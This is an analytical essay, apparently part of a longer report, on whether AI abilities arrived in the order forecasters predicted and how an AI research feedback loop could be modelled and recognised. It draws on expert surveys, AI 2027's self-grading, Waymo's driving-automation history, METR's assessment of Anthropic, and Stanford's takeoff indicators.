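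A general level is a poor trigger for safety measures by itself. A system that is only "Competent" on most tasks may be "Expert" at a dangerous one, so a company that waited for the overall rating to rise would act too late. Safety triggers also need clearer tests than a shared vocabulary does, because a company can argue that it has not crossed a vague threshold.

Whoever controls the definitions can change when a safeguard applies. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* notes that Google DeepMind has no set procedure for revising its levels or choosing their benchmarks. It does not treat this as evidence that the company rated AI systems strategically. But if a law required safeguards at the "Expert" level, a company could delay them by persuading whoever maintains the scale to add a few tasks that its model could not yet do.

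## Whether AI abilities arrived in the predicted order

In surveys since 2016, AI researchers have predicted when AI would gain particular abilities. Enough of those abilities have now arrived to check part of the predicted order.

### The 2023 survey

In October 2023, AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues the year before. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports when they expected AI to be able to do each of 39 tasks. Each person considered four tasks, which gave about 250 estimates per task.

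A task counted as feasible once one of the best-funded labs could get AI to do it within a year, if the lab chose to. A public success therefore shows that a task is feasible, but the lack of one may only mean that nobody has tried.

The table gives the year by which the combined forecast reached 50% for seven of the tasks and for the survey's broadest milestone, AI that can do everything:

| Ability, in predicted order | Predicted | State in December 2026 |
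|---|---|---|
| Build a website that takes payments | By 2028 | Feasible |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a typical clothing-store employee | By 2033 | Unclear |
| Match the best students in the Putnam mathematics competition | By 2033 | Feasible |
| Wire a new house | 2040 | No known example |
| Carry out a machine learning study and write it up for a leading conference | 2042 | Unclear |
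| Routinely prove theorems fit for top journals | 2045 | Mostly reached by August 2026 |
| Do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 | Not reached |
| Solve a famous open problem in mathematics | 2050 | Reached in November 2026 |

The famous problem is the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. A proof produced with AI settled it 24 years ahead of the forecast. Under the survey's wording, AI had to solve the problem "without more input from humans", so a proof that mathematicians helped to guide would not strictly count. But even if AI needed another ten years to do it fully independently, the forecast would still have been much too late.

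Within mathematics, AI abilities arrived in the predicted order. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that several AI systems got perfect scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2026, which suggests the Putnam is within reach. By mid-August, AI agents had settled more than a dozen open research questions with computer-checkable proofs. The Riemann hypothesis followed about three months later. The researchers had expected the last step from publishable theorems to a famous problem to take five years.

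Researchers predicted the wrong order for mathematics and other kinds of work. They expected a robot to wire a house before AI could prove publishable theorems. They may also have been wrong to expect AI to do machine learning research before it could prove such theorems. In mid-2026, *Situational Awareness*, a two-year scorecard of Aschenbrenner's forecasts, still called autonomous end-to-end research "undemonstrated".

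Laundry is hard to score because a video of a robot folding shirts does not settle the question unless it shows the robot keeping up with shop staff. But researchers no longer expect laundry to come decades before the Putnam. According to Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, the 2016 survey's median dates were 2021 for laundry and 2051 for the Putnam. By 2023 the laundry date had passed, and researchers expected both within ten years. In the 2025 journal version of the survey paper, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues still list laundry slightly ahead of the Putnam.

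The 2016 survey did better on the overall pace of progress. Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, judged that AI had reached ten of the survey's narrower milestones by then, compared with the nine researchers had expected. Their forecasts had a Brier score of 0.19. This score is the average squared gap between the probability given and what happened (1 or 0), so lower is better, and always answering 50% would score 0.25. Stretching or shrinking all the predicted waiting times by a factor of 1.5 would have made the score worse. But a forecaster can get the number of milestones right and still be wrong about which ones come first.

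### Two dates for nearly the same endpoint

The 2023 forecast is also inconsistent. It places AI that can do every task better than people three years before AI that can solve a famous open problem, even though solving such problems is one of those tasks.

The survey's best-known results contain a much larger contradiction. Researchers gave a 50% chance that machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but they gave the same chance for every *occupation* only by 2116. If machines can do all the tasks in a job, they can do the job, so the second date should not be later than the first, yet it is 69 years later.

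Grace and colleagues do not know why researchers gave later dates for automating all occupations than for automating all tasks, but they suggest several possible reasons. Before answering the question about occupations, researchers had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have made full automation seem further off. Some may have considered when employers would adopt the machines, despite instructions not to. Only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption.

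Another change in wording had a large effect. Half the researchers were given a probability and asked for the year by which an event would be that likely, and half were given a year and asked for the probability that the event would happen by then. For AI that can do every task, the first group's answers implied a 50% chance within 17 years and the second group's within 34.

Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, combined the task and occupation answers into one forecast, with a 20% chance of full automation by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. This avoids choosing between 2047 and 2116, but it averages very different answers. The middle half of the researchers put the chance by 2048 anywhere from 1% to 60%. Adamczewski also found that the 2047 date had been reported far more widely than the 2116 one.

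The researchers expected AI to be able to replace surgeons before it could replace AI researchers. In *AI 2027*, by contrast, AI takes over AI research early, which speeds up everything else. The order matters a great deal to a forecast of takeoff, but AI has not yet fully taken over either job.

### Easier tasks before harder ones

Ajeya Cotra's forecasts for 2026 allow a finer comparison. In January, Cotra chose an easier and a harder task in each of five fields, and gave AI about an 80% chance of doing the easier one by the end of the year and 20% for the harder one. Planned Obsolescence gives the results as of 13 August:

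| Field | Easier task (80%) | Harder task (20%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest 2026 Olympiad problem: done | Write a paper fit for a top journal: mathematics done, writing in doubt |
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old: done | Match a top player with 50 hours' practice at *Slay the Spire 2*: not done |
| Designing games | Make a simple two-hour story game: probably done | Make an excellent ten-hour text adventure or story game: not done |
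| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film: close | Make a ten-minute film of festival standard: not done |
| Logistics | Organize a child's birthday party: unclear | Organize a wedding for 100 guests: far off |

AI did not clearly manage the harder task before the easier one in any field. Across fields, however, AI had largely managed a mathematical task that Cotra had given a 20% chance when it had not yet clearly organized a birthday party, which she had given an 80% chance.

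The order within a field is partly guaranteed because some of these tasks include others. A good ten-minute film more or less contains a coherent four-minute one, and a long programming job contains many short ones. On average, AI has completed short software tasks before long ones.

The rule does not hold across different kinds of work. METR found much shorter time horizons for operating a computer through its screen than for software. Given that gap, a model that could handle two-hour programming tasks might manage only one to three minutes of clicking through menus.

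Forecasters can also get the order right and the pace wrong, as they did for time horizons in 2026. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey that began on 20 April, when the longest 80% time horizon was one and a half hours. Experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) both gave median forecasts of about three and a half hours for the end of the year. On 8 May, METR reported a horizon of three hours and six minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model, so most of the growth the forecasters had expected by December had happened in less than three weeks.

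### Grading *AI 2027*

The group behind *AI 2027* graded its own predictions for 2025. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) gives each measurable prediction a pace, where 1 means that progress matched the scenario and 0.5 means that it was half as fast. The overall pace was about 0.65, although the results varied widely:

| Prediction | Scenario | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
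| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's yearly revenue at its late-2025 rate | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| A leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Lead of the top US company over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The best coding score was 72% when the group made its prediction, and it then rose only about a fifth as much as expected. Computing power grew mostly on schedule. The group averaged its results by category because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power. Counting every prediction equally would have raised the average pace to 0.75.

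By adjusting its forecast with a single figure for pace, the group assumed that the scenario had the right events in the right order and that only the timing needed to change. At 65% of the predicted speed, the takeoff it had placed in 2027 would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029, or between mid-2028 and mid-2030 if growth in computing power and staff also slowed. The independent *AI 2027 Tracker* also mostly measures pace, since it marks predictions as ahead, on track or behind.

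Events can happen out of the predicted order when parts of a scenario move at different speeds. By early 2026, AI companies' revenue was ahead of the scenario, even though AI had not yet sped up AI research as much as predicted.

The evidence on research is poor, however. The blog Second Thoughts discussed the group's score of only 17% for this part of the scenario, and a reply explained that it was low mainly because the group had lowered its estimate of how much AI was already helping in early 2025. The scenario therefore started from too high a figure, which is a different mistake from expecting too much growth. A reader of the group's assessment pointed out that most of the data came from people's impressions of their own productivity, which METR's 2025 trial had shown to be unreliable.

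Most of the scenario's descriptions of 2025 were accurate. Agents for everyday errands struggled to find users while coding agents spread quickly, and AI helped with coding much more than with the rest of AI research. The scenario's main sequence, from automated coding to superintelligence, has not yet happened, and much of its order follows from how the group defined the milestones.

The scenario's pace has also become harder to match. It required an 80% time horizon of about three working weeks by the end of 2026. METR reported a horizon of three hours in May, which would have had to double about every six weeks to reach that length. The doubling time reported in November was 3.6 months.

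### Driving automation and the level Google skipped

Engineers have used numbered levels for driving automation for over a decade. SAE International, a standards body, defines six:

| Level | What the car does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives warnings or momentary help at most | Drives |
| 1 | Steers or controls its speed | Does the rest |
| 2 | Steers and controls its speed | Watches the road at all times |
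| 3 | Drives itself in certain conditions | May look away, but must take over when asked |
| 4 | Drives itself in certain conditions and can stop safely if it has to | Need not take over in those conditions |
| 5 | Drives itself anywhere a person could | Nothing |

Going by the level numbers, a company should build a Level 3 car before a Level 4 one. Around 2012, Google's self-driving project (later Waymo) did plan to start with a car that drove itself on motorways and left the rest to a person. According to Reuters' *Google ditched autopilot driving feature*, the company saw this as a quick way to get a product on the market.

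Google lent the cars to dozens of employees with long motorway commutes. According to Crider (2020), they could take their hands off the wheel but had to stay alert, and Google would watch them through a camera and take the car away if they broke the rules. The videos showed people texting, putting on makeup and, in one case, sleeping, at up to 56 miles an hour. Google ended the test after a few weeks, according to Jalopnik's *Google's Waymo Asked People To Test Its Semi-Autonomous Car Tech*, and turned to cars that never need a driver to take over.

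News reports called this the end of Google's work on Level 3, but a car whose driver must always pay attention is closer to Level 2. The result still counts against Level 3, because a driver who is allowed to look away will probably know even less about the traffic when the car asks for help. In CarAdvice's *Napping driver leads Google to end level-three Autonomous development*, Waymo's chief executive, John Krafcik, explains that it is hard to take over after losing "contextual" awareness of the road.

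Better technology can make this problem worse, because drivers become less alert as they start to trust a car that almost never makes mistakes. DSHR's Blog (2026) cites a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety in which drivers were more than six times as likely to look at their phones after a month of using adaptive cruise control, which only manages the car's speed. A company can therefore have good reason to skip the level at which its car is nearly good enough.

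Some carmakers chose to add automation gradually, which they could do because they already sold cars to people who drive them. In 2017 Audi was preparing to sell a Level 3 system in its A8 saloon in some markets. Google had no car buyers to keep, and could limit a taxi service to places where its cars worked well. Both approaches were available at the same time, much as Gerschenkron's latecomers could industrialize through banks or through the state.

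Google skipped the level as a product, though not necessarily as a technical step. During development, its cars must have been able to handle most of a journey, while test drivers sat behind the wheel to deal with the rest. A forecast might therefore get the order of AI abilities right even when companies release products in a different order.

### Many developers, almost one history

Dozens of companies have built capable AI models, but they provide fewer independent tests of any predicted order than their number suggests, because they have so much in common. Their language models nearly all descend from the transformer, a design that Google researchers published in 2017, and learn from much of the same public text. Staff move between companies, and Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI. Companies that are behind also train their models on the leading models' answers. This overlap helps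 explain why the top American companies were within two months of one another, and why *Situational Awareness* put the best Chinese open models three to six months behind.

Statisticians have a formula for how much information related cases provide about an average:

effective number of cases = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here *n* is the number of cases and *r* is their correlation, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). Five AI developers with a correlation of 0.9 would count as only about 1.1 independent cases. Rostow's thirteen countries influenced one another too, but with a correlation of 0.2 they would count as almost four. Both correlations are invented, but the contrast is probably realistic.

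Another reader of the *AI 2027* grading objected to calling any company the leader, because each had focused on different things and was ahead in different areas. These differences could show whether the order in which abilities arrive depends on what a company chooses to work on, but they are small compared with the differences between Britain and Japan.

It is hard to tell why AI became capable of research mathematics so early. The reason may be that a computer can check a proof, which gives developers a cheap and reliable way to train models, while a robot has to practise on real shirts or in a realistic simulation. If so, any developer should find mathematics easier to automate than housework. But the leading companies also chose to spend far more on language models than on robots, and no comparable group made the opposite choice. Driving is the closest comparison available. Its developers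 relied on different sensors, data and safety rules, and they did not all follow the same order.

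## How self-sustaining progress would work and be recognized

Rostow's take-off ends in growth that sustains itself. Progress in AI might also become self-sustaining if AI did the research that improves AI, because each improvement would help produce the next. A short equation describes when this loop would speed up and when it would fade, but recognizing the loop while it is under way is harder.

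### A model of the loop

Software efficiency, *A*, is the amount of ability that developers get from a given amount of computation. How fast it grows depends on research effort, *R*, and on how far developers have already improved it:

growth rate of A is proportional to R^a × A^(−b)

The exponent *a* measures how much adding research speeds up efficiency growth. If *a* is 1, doubling research doubles the growth rate. The exponent is lower if researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent *b* measures how quickly good ideas run out. If *b* is 1, doubling efficiency halves the growth rate that the same amount of research produces.

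Returns to research (*a*/*b*) are the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. While people do the research, efficiency can grow steadily whatever the returns are. If returns are 0.5 and a company doubles its research effort every year, efficiency doubles every two years for as long as it can keep expanding its research.

Now suppose that AI does all the research, so that *R* rises in proportion to *A*. The equation becomes:

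growth rate of A is proportional to A^(a−b)

The table shows what happens if *a* is 1 and efficiency takes 12 months to double the first time:

| | b = 0.5 | b = 1 | b = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns to research | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Growth rate after each doubling | Rises by 41% | Stays the same | Halves |
| Months for the first four doublings | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 | 12, 12, 12, 12 | 12, 24, 48, 96 |

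When *b* is 0.5, doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings would fit into 41 months. Something would stop this in practice, as with Roodman's projection of world output. When *b* is 2, efficiency rises by the same amount each year instead of the same proportion.

Rostow's 10% investment threshold was supposed to separate stagnation from steady growth. In this model, progress slows when returns to research are below 1, holds steady at 1, and accelerates above 1. This threshold has a firmer basis than Rostow's because the direction of change reverses there. But economists can look up investment, whereas nobody can look up the returns to research in a company's accounts.

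### Estimating the returns

If efficiency and research effort have both grown steadily for a long time, a forecaster can estimate the returns by comparing them:

returns to research ≈ log(yearly gain in efficiency) ÷ log(yearly growth in research effort)

Published estimates of the yearly gain in efficiency run from about 1.6-fold to tenfold, with the best support for about threefold. The growth rates for research effort in this table are invented:

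| Yearly gain in efficiency | Returns if effort doubles each year | Returns if effort quadruples each year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 3-fold | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| 10-fold | 3.3 | 1.7 |

Even with the efficiency gain fixed at threefold, returns could be above or below 1. Research effort is also hard to measure, since it includes staff, the help they get from AI and the computation they use for experiments. If some of the efficiency gain came from training on a rival's answers, the estimate would be too high. Estimates from past research also describe a time when people did most of the work, so returns could be different once AI does most of it.

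Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the loop into three links:

1. More capable AI does more research work.
2. More research work raises total research effort, which also depends on computation.
3. More research effort makes AI more capable.

Recent evidence from Anthropic persuaded Davidson that the link from capability to research work was much stronger than he had thought. He only slightly raised his estimate of the strength of the link from effort to capability. He now considers accelerating progress more likely, but thinks it "still could go either way".

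### Scarce computation for experiments

Davidson's remaining doubts are mostly about the middle link. Researchers have to test their ideas by training models, and a company has a limited number of chips. If AI came up with ten times as many ideas but the company could test no more than before, the extra ideas might add very little.

In the strictest version of this view, which Davidson attributes to some economists, the slower-growing input determines how fast research progresses, so research would not speed up until computation grew faster too. Anthropic's progress seems to have sped up without faster growth in computation, so the strict version looks wrong if AI caused the speed-up.

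A weaker version is much harder to rule out. Suppose a research project takes three months of thinking and programming and one month of waiting for experiments. If AI makes the thinking and programming ten times as fast, the project takes 1.3 months, about a third of the original time. Further improvements in AI can't bring it below one month, because the experiments still take that long.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a more flexible model, in which labour and computation are about equally important and more of one can partly make up for a shortage of the other. With computation fixed, research speeds up by the square root of the gain in labour:

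| Speed-up of researchers' work | Research speed-up if experiments always take a month | Research speed-up in Cotra's model |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.1 times | 3.2 times |
| 100 times | 3.9 times | 10 times |
| 1,000 times | 4 times | 32 times |

The two columns are nearly identical at a tenfold speed-up. A company's research could therefore become three times as fast without the company knowing whether it was close to the limit.

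Scarce computation also raises the threshold for acceleration. In Cotra's model, if labour grows in proportion to *A* but computation doesn't grow, the exponent in the equation falls from *a* − *b* to *a*/2 − *b*. Returns to research then have to exceed 2 instead of 1. With *a* at 1 and *b* at 0.5, the loop would run at a steady pace instead of speeding up by 41% with each doubling.

Davidson also worries that many of the best new methods may appear only when developers train larger models, in which case better ideas could not replace larger training runs. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's researchers saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This counts against both worries, but Anthropic redacted the details, so outsiders can't check the reasoning.

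A blocked loop would resemble a stalled take-off. In both, growth speeds up when one shortage ends, then slows when another begins to limit it. A country may find money for factories and then lack people to manage them, just as an AI company may automate programming and then run short of chips. In either case, the slowdown is hard to predict from the early growth.

A stalled AI company would probably be better off than a stalled country, though. It could keep improving its models as it bought more chips, and Davidson expects full automation of AI research to make progress two to three times faster even if progress never accelerates after that. Better models also earn more revenue, which pays for more computation. This feedback loop would be wider and slower because companies have to make the chips and build the data centres.

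### Habakkuk's objection

According to Deaver, the historian H. J. Habakkuk had a more basic objection, that "self-sustaining growth" meant no more than ordinary growth but seemed to imply that a country could rely on growth to continue automatically after one or two critical decades. Habakkuk thought that people could identify a take-off with confidence only after growth had lasted. A. K. Cairncross asked whether take-off was a real break with the past or simply faster growth.

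The same problem arises with AI. Suppose a model's score on some index rises by 10 points in one year and 20 in the next. A single improvement, such as a better way to train models, could have doubled the pace permanently, or a feedback loop could have begun:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One lasting improvement | 10 points | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| An accelerating loop | 10 points | 20 | 40 | 80 |

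Epoch AI fits seven trends to test whether AI capabilities have accelerated. One is a straight line, one is a line that can bend at one date, and one uses separate lines for reasoning models and other models. The other four can keep getting steeper, as progress would in a feedback loop. Nobody could tell these trends apart after two years, because with only a few results since the change of pace, several of them can fit about equally well.

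The growth rate of a total can also rise when the growth rates of its parts do not. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, adds up the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini. Their combined revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in 2026 up to the time of writing. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the total's growth sped up mainly because Anthropic's share increased. AI capabilities could appear to accelerate in the same way if a company that was already improving faster took the lead.

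Historians can wait for more data, but people preparing for AI takeoff may not be able to. In the loop with *b* at 0.5, the first three doublings take 26 months and all the rest combined take less than 15 months. By the time the pattern was clear, most of the warning time would have passed.

One way to avoid relying on hindsight is to ask what would happen without people. *Six milestones for AI automation* (Cotra, 2026) defines full automation of AI research as the point at which firing all the leading company's technical staff would slow its progress by less than 25%. An earlier milestone, "adequacy", is reached when AI can make any progress at all without them. Cotra notes that no major sector of the economy has reached even adequacy, because output would stop completely if people left. The definition can be applied without waiting for decades of growth, but no company is likely to test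 it directly by firing its researchers.

### METR's estimate for Anthropic

In November 2026 METR published evidence that Anthropic's progress had sped up. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on internal data from the company, which could remove any non-public information before publication. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the assessment took eleven weeks and included about fifteen interviews with staff.

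METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave multiples from 1.1 to 2.9.

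Including other developers' models reduced the estimate to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. An unusually slow period before October 2025 would also make the later progress look faster.

METR guessed that AI had caused about 80% of the current acceleration. On the simplest reading, progress was twice as fast as before, and without AI's help it would have been about 1.2 times as fast. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but it thought other factors had probably contributed to the initial speed-up in late 2025.

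If METR is right, AI must have sped up the researchers' own work by much more than a factor of two. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, explains why:

1. Models improve through better methods and more computation. If each used to contribute half of the progress and computation kept growing at its old rate, methods would have to improve three times as fast to double the total.
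2. Researchers need computation for experiments too. In Cotra's square-root model, tripling the pace of research requires nine times as much labour.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the gain in labour has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace.

Allowing for uncertainty in these steps, Cotra estimates a gain in labour of very roughly ten times. Anthropic's staff informally estimate about 12 times. The two figures are close, but METR's 2025 trial showed that programmers can badly misjudge how much AI helps them. Cotra's figure also depends on the assumed balance between labour and computation. If labour counted for only a third of research effort, tripling the pace would take 27 times as much labour.

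Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. METR's estimate compares one year with an earlier period, so it cannot show whether the acceleration is a lasting one-time increase or a loop that will keep compounding. A steady doubled pace would still be informative, because AI would have to contribute more each year to offset the loss of easy ideas.

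METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training an AI system, though researchers described "signs of life" that suggested it might soon. So the evidence points to AI helping people do research much faster, which is weaker than the model's assumption that AI does all the research. METR is also uncertain how benchmark scores relate to broader abilities.

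The redactions matter a great deal because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks the results for unreleased models rule out the interpretation that progress jumped once, with Anthropic's Mythos model, and otherwise kept the same pace. He grants that this interpretation is reasonable for anyone who looked only at public models. He also notes that the forecaster Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, so not everyone who accepts METR's estimate had predicted it.

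### A threshold met in advance

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". As Cotra describes it, the company meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. The speedup must also plausibly come from AI's role in research rather than from faster growth in computation.

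Anthropic's position changed quickly. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's public risk report in August described AI as speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and it considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in that version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

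On 10 November, in an amended filing for its planned share sale, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. It based this judgment on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". Cotra had already concluded from METR's findings that Anthropic had crossed the threshold.

The disagreement about current models is smaller than it looks. METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 includes values above and below two, and the difference between 1.97 and 2 is far too small to measure. The result also depends on the baseline. If a company averaged 10 points a year in the earlier period, reached 12 over its fastest sustained stretch, and now gains 20, it has doubled its average pace. But the policy uses the fastest stretch as the baseline, so under it the company's progress is only 1.7 times as fast.

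Including expected progress partly answers Habakkuk's objection, because Anthropic can act before it has proof. A safety rule that required several years of confirmed acceleration might come into force too late. But acting early relies on a forecast, and development planners also expected growth to sustain itself. Anthropic's announcement shows what the company predicts, and perhaps how seriously it takes the prediction. Outsiders can't judge how likely the prediction is to come true without seeing the forecasts behind the announcement.

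The announcement also came from a company with a lot of money at stake. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reported that Anthropic's share sale could be the largest ever. Investors might welcome faster progress or worry about the restrictions it could bring, so it is unclear which way this would bias the company. METR's review is useful partly because METR took no payment for it, though METR depended on Anthropic for access.

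### Nordhaus's six tests and the Stanford tracker

A forecaster who distrusts any single measure can watch several. In 2021 the Nobel laureate William Nordhaus proposed six tests for an approaching "economic singularity", in which improvements in information technology make growth rise ever faster. He concluded that it was not near. Stanford Digital Economy Lab includes three of his tests among the 12 indicators in its takeoff tracker. The readings here are from June 2026:

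| Nordhaus's test | Stanford's treatment |
|---|---|
| Businesses can readily substitute capital for labour | Left out: hard to estimate regularly |
| Productivity growth rises | Neutral |
| Capital's share of income rises | Strong evidence |
| Capital grows faster than output, perhaps at an increasing rate | Left out: the ratio might eventually fall instead |
| Information capital, such as computers and software, becomes a larger share of all capital | Strong evidence on one measure, mild on two |
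| More productivity growth escapes the official statistics | Left out: no regular data |

Stanford's other indicators include interest rates and electricity generation. Interest rates could give early warning, because people who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, so lenders demand higher rates. Real rates were high but within their historical range. Electricity generation provided mild evidence.

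The lab also estimates how much of each dollar spent on a product pays for capital rather than labour across the whole supply chain. If this share reached 100%, machines could make more machines without human work, which would be the physical counterpart of AI improving itself. For electronics, the share was flat or slightly falling.

To rate an indicator, the lab fits a trend to data from about 1997 to 2019 and measures how much the figures usually vary around it. It then simulates the indicator staying around its 2010 level with the same variation. A result at or above the 95th percentile of the simulations counts as strong evidence of takeoff, and one between the 80th and 95th as mild evidence. A result at or below the 20th percentile counts as evidence against takeoff.

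Five of the 12 indicators gave at least mild evidence. If the indicators were independent and nothing had changed since 2010, the chance of five or more doing so would be about 1 in 14. The true chance is higher because some indicators overlap. For example, two of the five use the same figures for software and research.

Under the lab's method, an old trend can also count as new evidence. Suppose an indicator has risen by 0.2 percentage points a year since 1997. By 2026 it is 3.2 points above its 2010 level, which may be well outside its usual variation even though its growth has never sped up. The lab chose this method to give credit for trends that persist. Both of its strong indicators have kept rising as they did before, so they could be part of a long shift towards takeoff, but they do not show a recent break.

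### Choosing the weights

Using several indicators makes a forecaster less likely to mistake a fluctuation in one of them for a takeoff. But the forecaster then has to decide how much each one matters. Suppose strong evidence scores 2 points, mild evidence 1 and neutral evidence 0. The average score depends on which of Stanford's indicators count:

| Indicators included | Average score |
|---|---|
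| All 12, weighted equally | 0.6 |
| Output growth and the two measures of productivity growth | 0 |
| The three measures of information capital | 1.3 |

As with the benchmarks in a composite index, weighting the measures equally is not neutral, because adding another measure of software would raise the average even if the economy had not changed.

It can even be unclear which way an indicator should move during a takeoff. Nordhaus expected capital to grow faster than output as a singularity approached, which would raise the ratio of capital to output. The Stanford lab thinks that might happen at first, but that each unit of capital would eventually produce more, so the ratio would fall. A forecaster could therefore count a rising ratio as evidence for or against a takeoff, depending on how far along the takeoff was supposed to be.

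It is better to use the indicators to test particular links in the loop. METR did something like this when it looked at computation and staff numbers alongside benchmark scores. If scores had risen faster because Anthropic was buying computation faster, the acceleration would have been a spending boom. Computation was not growing faster, so AI's help became a more likely explanation.

Davidson points out that if progress is faster but AI didn't cause the speedup, research effort must now produce larger gains, perhaps because reinforcement learning opened up easy improvements. Such gains would also strengthen the loop in which AI speeds up AI research, unless the easy improvements ran out before AI could take over the research.
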